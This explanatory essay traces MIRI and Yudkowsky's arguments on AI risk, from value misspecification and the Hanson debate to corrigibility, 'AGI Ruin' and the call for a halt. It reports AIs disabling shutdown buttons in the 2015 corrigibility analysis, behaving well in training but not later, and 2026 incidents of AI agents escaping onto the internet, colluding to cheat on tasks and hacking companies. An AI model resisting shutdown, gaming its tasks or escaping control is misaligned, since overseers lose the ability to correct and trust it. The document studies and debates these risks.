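In 2023 these essays became evidence in a dispute about language models. Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), agreed that nobody at MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. But he thought they had expected it to be hard both to produce an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would and to make an AI care about maximising it.

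Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had largely overcome the first difficulty. It gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant. Anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and read the answer, which is more useful than knowledge hidden inside a machine that might lie. He claimed only that MIRI should now consider alignment somewhat easier than before, not that GPT-4 cared about human values.

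In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had not believed at any point since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict human approval. He said the complexity of wishes mattered because all of it had to get into the AI's preferences. In 2024 he expanded on this, suggesting, purely as an illustration, that the necessary information might come to 13,333 bits. He wrote that the essay was about how much information had to go into the preferences, and that it left open how hard it would be to put it there. He also pointed out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI and has no beliefs that could be wrong.

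The wording of the 2007 essay supports him on this point. It says that "a genie must share the same values that led you to make the wish", which is about what the genie wants. But most of the essay is about the difficulty of writing a wish down, which is the difficulty Barnett was discussing. Others at the Institute drew a broader lesson from it. In *Value is complex and fragile* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, told readers to picture advanced AI as an Outcome Pump. He wrote that a mind that had not evolved alongside humans "wouldn't know what not to do."

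There is also evidence that language models surprised MIRI. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another person's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceding that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early.

Commenters disagreed about whether this ability helps. One summed up Barnett's proposal as a short piece of code that asks GPT what is good, and Barnett accepted the summary. A critic replied that code that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers would be just as short. Others thought this comparison was unfair because a person on the phone is much slower than the AI and lacks the context, while a language model can be part of the AI itself.

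Barnett is right that the order of events matters, because if machines understand human values before they become dangerous, developers can use that understanding in training. But Yudkowsky is also right that a good judge outside the AI does not give the AI good preferences, since a powerful AI might look for ways to fool the judge. Rereading an essay from 2007 cannot settle their disagreement.

### Ten bits

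Both essays worry about a process that is very good at reaching a small target. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure this. Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the process prefers them, then count those at least as good as the one it achieved:

power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the result)

If only one possible outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one achieved, the optimization power is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good, so one in a million is about 20 bits.

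The calculation depends on knowing what the process prefers. Otherwise, after any 30 coin flips, someone could claim that a mind had wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits. To prevent this, Yudkowsky required that assuming a mind make the whole account of events shorter, even after including a description of the mind's goals and power.

Setting a two-way switch that decides whether the world survives takes one bit, so the number of bits does not measure how much a result matters. It doesn't measure effort either, and commenters complained that a lucky guess scores the same as a long search. Another commenter noted that a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimizer is present if any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. The number of bits also depends on what counts as doing nothing, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which compares this measure with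 later ones, starts from a default distribution of outcomes.

Yudkowsky admitted that nobody could calculate the exact figure for most real problems, but he wanted an ideal to compare real methods with. He defined intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains.

### The risk chapter

In 2005 Yudkowsky wrote chapters for "Global Catastrophic Risks", an academic collection that Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published in 2008. His chapter on AI, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", brought his case to readers outside the mailing lists.

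In it he distinguished philosophical failure, in which people build what they intended but it is a bad idea, from technical failure, in which the system does something its builders did not intend. He illustrated technical failure with a story, probably a legend, about a neural network meant to detect camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. In the same way, an AI that learned to value smiling faces might eventually fill space with microscopic smiley faces. The example supports Yudkowsky's later statement that he worried about what ends up in an AI's preferences. It also supports Barnett's view, because the trouble begins when people fail to specify what they want.

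In the same chapter, Yudkowsky returned to the question of whether self-improvement sustains itself, and compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 more, so the reaction grew. If each improvement to an AI leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement starts a chain of about 1,667 in all, which then dies out. At 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. He concluded that an AI could advance slowly for years and then very quickly, and that the first one to cross the threshold might determine everything that followed.

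### The debate with Hanson

Like Yudkowsky, Hanson thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, with enormous effects, and that some people should work on making it friendly. Their blog debate took place in November and December 2008, and MIRI published it as an ebook in 2013. They disagreed mainly about whether a single hand-coded AI might go suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10 per cent.

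Yudkowsky's best argument was again about feedback. An AI, unlike human scientists, could improve the mind making the improvements. He thought this process would normally either stall or accelerate rapidly. For progress to continue at a pace people could follow, the returns would have to diminish at just the right rate. He doubted that the process would stall, because evolution had got from apes to humans without any sign that the steps were getting much harder. He also expected one project to keep its lead, since an AI's discoveries about its own design might be of little use to AIs built differently.

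Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors to fund a set of tools that would improve one another. It plans to develop them privately, then take over one industry after another. He compared UberTool to Douglas Engelbart's team, which developed the computer mouse in the 1960s and used its own tools to build better ones. Engelbart's ideas spread widely, but his team did not take over the world. Hanson thought this was typical, because progress comes from many small innovations in many places, and those who trade and borrow outpace those who work alone.

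Hanson's forecast was gradual only compared with Yudkowsky's. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed and every 15 years under industry. He thought another similar jump could cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, probably through computer copies of human brains.

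Yudkowsky objected that past trends are a poor guide when their causes change. Hanson answered that a new theory of growth deserves little trust until someone has tested it on past cases. The feedback argument is weak on this point because it describes what happens at a given rate of return without showing what the rate will be. Yudkowsky (2013) took up the problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he proposed writing down curves for the returns on reinvested intelligence so that each side could say which assumptions history had ruled out.

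Yudkowsky and Hanson both later said that events supported them. Longterm Wiki quotes Yudkowsky as saying that reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", and that Hanson's view did not allow for a system as general as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Hanson still argued in 2023 that a sudden takeover by one AI required a series of unlikely assumptions. Yudkowsky was closer to right about generality, since one language model can do many tasks that Hanson expected to need separate systems. But these models learned from a vast amount of human writing, on hardware that only rich organisations can afford. That is closer to Hanson's picture of accumulated knowledge and capital than to a small team with a brilliant design.

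Generality is also not evidence of an explosion, which requires each gain in AI to lead to another at least as large. Several companies are still competing at the front of the field, so Hanson has been closer to right so far about whether one project would leave the rest behind.

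## Arbital and the call for a halt, 2010 to 2026

By 2010 Yudkowsky had argued at length that nobody can reduce what people value to a short rule. He then tried to work out what kind of AI people could build without such a rule. Much of this work appeared on Arbital, a website he thought up in 2014 as a successor to Wikipedia. Each page would explain one idea, and the site would arrange the pages to suit what a reader already knew.

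A small company began building Arbital in 2015 but never found enough writers. *What's up with Arbital?* (2017), the team's notice to its followers, reports that people who said they would love such a site usually imagined someone else writing it. The project ended that year. Yudkowsky had written about 250,000 words there, mostly on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to aim at what its makers intend. The neglected site became slow and stopped accepting new accounts. In February 2025 the LessWrong team and MIRI announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that they had moved its public pages to LessWrong. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, a selection of the alignment articles published the same month, suggests that few people had read them because the site never became popular.

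### A smaller job for the first AI

On Arbital, Yudkowsky recommended coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) only to builders extremely confident that they could align an advanced AI on a complicated target. He thought a project's first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, should probably be a task AGI, and that the project might agree on CEV for its second AI.

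Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task-directed AGI as an AI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort. It can stop to ask questions, and it needs only enough power for the job. Telling it to cure cancer without killing the patients would still be hard, but perhaps easier than describing everything people value. Yudkowsky thought this approach might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". But whoever gives the orders has enormous power, and the temptation to abuse it lasts as long as the AI is in use.

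He also became more cautious about CEV. In 2004 he had given the programmers no extra vote. He now considered what to do if 90 per cent of humanity, even after extrapolation, would happily create artificial people and hurt them. He proposed letting the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors reject the result. A second attempt would then leave out the parts of people's volitions that, given unchecked power, would act without caring about others.

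In 2023 he accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to one way of settling disagreements, in which people bargain from a starting point where each has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose, to simplify, that 1 per cent of people would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else, while any other dictator would give everyone a future worth 1. For an ordinary person the lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, so that person would do better to let the 1 per cent have everything in return for a future worth 0. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who might miss this problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

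A limited order is safe only if the AI treats it as limited. Yudkowsky used "mild optimization" to mean that an AI told to paint one car pink paints one car and stops, without trying for a slightly better score. Forbidding particular harms would not be enough, because a capable planner takes the "nearest unblocked strategy", the next best plan that nobody thought to forbid. In a "context disaster", an AI behaves well during training, while it is weaker, but badly once it is smarter or has new options. Yudkowsky also wanted the task to be worth the risk. He called such a task a "pivotal act", meaning one that greatly improves the future even a billion years on, for example by ending the danger that somebody else builds an unsafe AI.

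Restricting the AI's powers is also harder than it sounds. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky (2017) warned that an AI can often derive a particular ability from more general ones, so leaving that ability out may achieve little.

Paul Christiano objected in Arbital's comments that an AI that had to wait for human decisions would fall far behind its rivals. He suggested that it predict what its users would say and consult them only occasionally. He expected most of its mistakes to be harmless, since an AI doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that users won't order their own deaths. Yudkowsky replied that an AI searching for plans people would approve might correctly predict their approval of an extreme plan that they would approve by mistake and that would then kill them. But Christiano had already said that nobody should have an AI search for plans in that way. His version would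 predict an instruction and follow it, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to it only if such a search arises elsewhere in the system.

### The off switch

Both of them wanted people to be able to step in when something went wrong. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examined what this requires. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein worked at MIRI, and their co-authors were Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. At a minimum, it must:

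- tolerate attempts to change it or switch it off, and preferably help with them;
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- repair broken safety measures, or at least report them;
- make sure that any new AI it builds is corrigible too.

In 2001 Yudkowsky had hoped that an AI unsure of its goals would listen to its programmers. Soares and colleagues explain why uncertainty is not enough. Suppose the programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by saying that they are dissatisfied. The AI may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and eager to find out, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. The mistake is in the rule it uses to learn what is good, and it isn't uncertain about that rule.

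They also rejected penalties for deception, since an AI with a reason to deceive would look for a method that the penalty did not cover. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted an AI with no reason to resist, and studied the simplest case, a shutdown button.

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 to an AI and shutting down is worth 0. There is a one-half chance that somebody will press the shutdown button, and disabling it lowers the AI's payoff by 1. If the AI leaves the button alone, its expected payoff is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0, or 5. If it disables the button, it gets 10 − 1, or 9. It therefore disables the button.

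One remedy is to compensate the AI for shutting down. The idea goes back to Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator. A clever AI would try to take control of the guard or the explosives, unless it did not care whether they went off. In the 2015 version, the compensation for each action the AI might take is:

compensation = expected value of the task if nobody presses the button − expected value of shutting down if somebody does

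In the example this is 10 − 0, or 10. Leaving the button alone is now worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10, or 10, and disabling it is still worth 9. So the AI leaves the button alone and shuts down if somebody presses it.

But it has no reason to keep the button working. If a wire comes loose and repairing it reduces the AI's utility by 0.01, the AI gets 9.99 by repairing it and 10 by ignoring it. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that the AI will accept any gain on its task, however small, even if doing so badly damages its ability to shut down. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it will make no effort to ensure that the machines stop when somebody presses the button.

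The compensation can also give the AI a reason to press the button itself. In their example, an AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the AI builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, when the task is worth 10. The compensation rises to match, so the AI expects 10 either way. This happens because the AI uses conditional reasoning, which values the task only across the cases where the button stays unpressed. Soares and colleagues thought that some form of counterfactual reasoning, about what would happen if nobody pressed the button, might solve this. But they saw no easy fix for the neglected wire and left the problem open.

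*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped human control. Soares and colleagues had considered that an AI that wanted this too much and could not reach the shutdown button might do harm until somebody pressed it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* treats this danger as manageable, though that would depend on how easily the AI could reach the button itself.

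*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* points out that the 2015 results follow from ordinary expected utility maximisation, in which an agent always picks the action with the best average outcome. The results are therefore a weaker guide to AIs that work differently, and Soares and colleagues acknowledged that a solution might have to abandon the framework. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would think of itself as its developers do, as unfinished and perhaps needing correction from outside. He had tried to design one in 2001, and on Arbital he listed designing such an AI as a hard problem.

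In 2017 he and Soares also published "Functional Decision Theory", in which they argued that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. But by late 2021 both felt their alignment research had failed, and they were putting more effort into explaining why they expected disaster.

### Warnings in public

Yudkowsky had already explained, in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (October 2017), why he thought people would not react in time. He described an experiment in which a room filled with smoke. 75 per cent of the students who were alone reported it, but only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke did so. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, and he thought AI would provide no such signal. He also thought experts might not foresee general AI. In 1939 the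 physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. This is a good argument against waiting for experts to agree, but it does not show that the danger is near.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky began the written debates that MIRI published as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pointed out that deep learning had produced powerful AI without the self-improvement that Yudkowsky had emphasised when arguing against Hanson. Ngo asked why anyone should trust his other big idea, that a sufficiently capable AI will pursue goals by planning. Yudkowsky answered that this idea was simpler and did not depend on self-improvement.

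He and Christiano also disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. As a test, they each forecast whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but his lowest figure was only twice Christiano's.

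On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, but that people should still try to improve its odds of survival. He measured dignity by the logarithm of those odds, so each doubling of the odds counts the same, and going from a 1 per cent chance of survival to about 2 per cent adds as much dignity as going from 33 per cent to 50. Posting on April Fools' Day let readers treat it as a joke, but his pessimism was sincere.

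He gave his reasons that June in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". He calls it a "poorly organized list of individual rants" in the preamble, but most of its 43 points belong to one argument. An AI able to perform a pivotal act is also able to kill everyone. Its makers must succeed on the first attempt that matters, because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again. They have to train it while it is weak and hope that it still behaves well when it is strong. Training it towards a goal does not ensure that it will want that goal. Natural selection similarly favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people invented contraception. And if one group holds back, another will soon build the AI.

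Yudkowsky saw two ways to align such an AI and thought neither would work. An AI that pursued something like CEV was too complicated to get right the first time, while a corrigible one would act against the reasons that usually lead an agent with goals to protect itself. He would accept as a success a powerful AI that did the necessary work with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people.

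### Replies to "AGI Ruin"

Christiano replied two weeks later in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that AI might well take power from humanity permanently, and that people must succeed on the first critical attempt. But he said Yudkowsky often confused this second point with the claim that people can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures, which Christiano rejected. He also expected AIs to help with alignment research before they could build the kind of technology Yudkowsky feared, and thought many smaller improvements could reduce the danger without a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's best answer is the context disaster, in which a fix that works on weak AIs fails on strong ones. That possibility makes early lessons less reliable, but far from worthless.

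In March 2023 Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, criticised the comparison of AI training with evolution in "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'", a response to a podcast interview. Evolution selected genes that set up a brain and a system of rewards, but it didn't adjust anyone's brain during their lifetime. People learned their values from experience. Training adjusts an AI's network directly, step by step. Pope thought this was more like a person's learning than the evolution of a species, and people usually do come to value things connected with what rewarded them.

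Yudkowsky said the post was long and asked Pope for his strongest point. His defenders say the comparison needs to show only that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. It does show that, but Yudkowsky was almost certain that this would happen, and to justify that he needs the two processes to be alike in the respects Pope questioned.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel asked how far people should trust Yudkowsky's judgement. He granted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the risk for longer than anyone and had developed many of the original arguments. But he also listed a series of dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions by Yudkowsky, beginning with nanotechnology, and saw little sign that Yudkowsky had learned from them. Defenders complained that Garfinkel had picked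 out the failures, including some from Yudkowsky's youth. Garfinkel later said that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly. His criticism is a good reason to doubt Yudkowsky's extreme confidence, but it does not answer the arguments in "AGI Ruin".

### The halt

In March 2023 an open letter called for AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. His *Time* magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for a worldwide and indefinite end to large training runs and a limit on the computing power anyone could use, with no exceptions for governments or armies. It also called for tracking all graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, and said countries should "be willing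 to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected any ban to leave the work to people who ignored it, and eventually perhaps to one person in a basement. He now proposed using force against people who ignored a ban. To guard against the person working alone, he wanted the limit on computing power to fall as training methods improved. This could delay the work for a long time, but the limit might eventually have to cover ordinary computers. MIRI has since worked on the details, and its papers from 2025 include a proposed international agreement and a study of how much computing power researchers need to invent better methods.

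Yudkowsky defended the policy again in April 2026, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He now described a treaty that would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. He admitted that this relied on force, but said that people could foresee that force and avoid it by obeying the law, unlike violence by individuals, which he rejected. He argued that such violence would also fail, since other companies would buy the chips and carry on, and that shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity.

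He also complained that opponents had invented quotations in which he called for bombing or nuking datacentres. He had meant conventional strikes by states, as a last resort, to enforce a treaty. His example was an unmonitored datacentre in North Korea, a country he said was believed to have around 50 nuclear bombs. He doubted that North Korea would use them in response to a strike, but he supported striking despite the risk. Taking that risk makes much more sense to someone who thinks an unsupervised AI would almost certainly kill everyone than to someone who puts the chance at a few per cent.

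### The book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", published on 16 September 2025. The "it" is a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. They argue that companies grow AIs more than they design them, by adjusting billions of numbers that nobody understands. They expect the resulting AI to have goals its makers never chose, and they argue that a superintelligence pursuing those goals would have no reason to leave people alive.

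Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found the book's prose persuasive but its central thesis unproven. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that nobody could test the book's story before the catastrophe, and that the book relied on parables while present AIs mostly behave well. One reader answered that Yudkowsky had long ago criticised people who insist on a single kind of evidence. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in "'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology" (2024), where a salesman for a Ponzi scheme points out that investors have always been paid so far. The story is a fair warning against trusting a good record when conditions are about to change. The analogy is limited, however, because investors can learn how a Ponzi scheme works, and nobody yet understands in the same detail what AIs will want.

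In Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a reviewer accepted that an AI might destroy humanity but still wanted to build it, because he thought of future AIs as his grandchildren. Yudkowsky had held a similar view in 2000.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), published on the book's first anniversary, lists events since the book's publication. That summer, groups of AI agents at OpenAI had escaped onto the internet, worked together to cheat on their tasks and hacked other companies. These incidents support the book's claim that training produces behaviour nobody asked for. They also gave people failures to study before a fatal one, as Christiano had predicted. Yudkowsky doubts that studying such failures will be enough. In May he had published "Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness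 upon ASI", a LessWrong essay about having only one chance with artificial superintelligence (ASI).

Some of his critics have become more worried. In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there was a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. He wanted laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the chance of disaster at 50 per cent if companies went ahead as fast as possible. He still hoped that AIs would help to solve alignment along the way.

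Ege Erdil, one of the book's critics, remained less alarmed. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), another interview that month, reported that Erdil saw about a 20 per cent chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. He still agreed that the world needed a plan, and that countries should stop antagonising China if they might need a global treaty.
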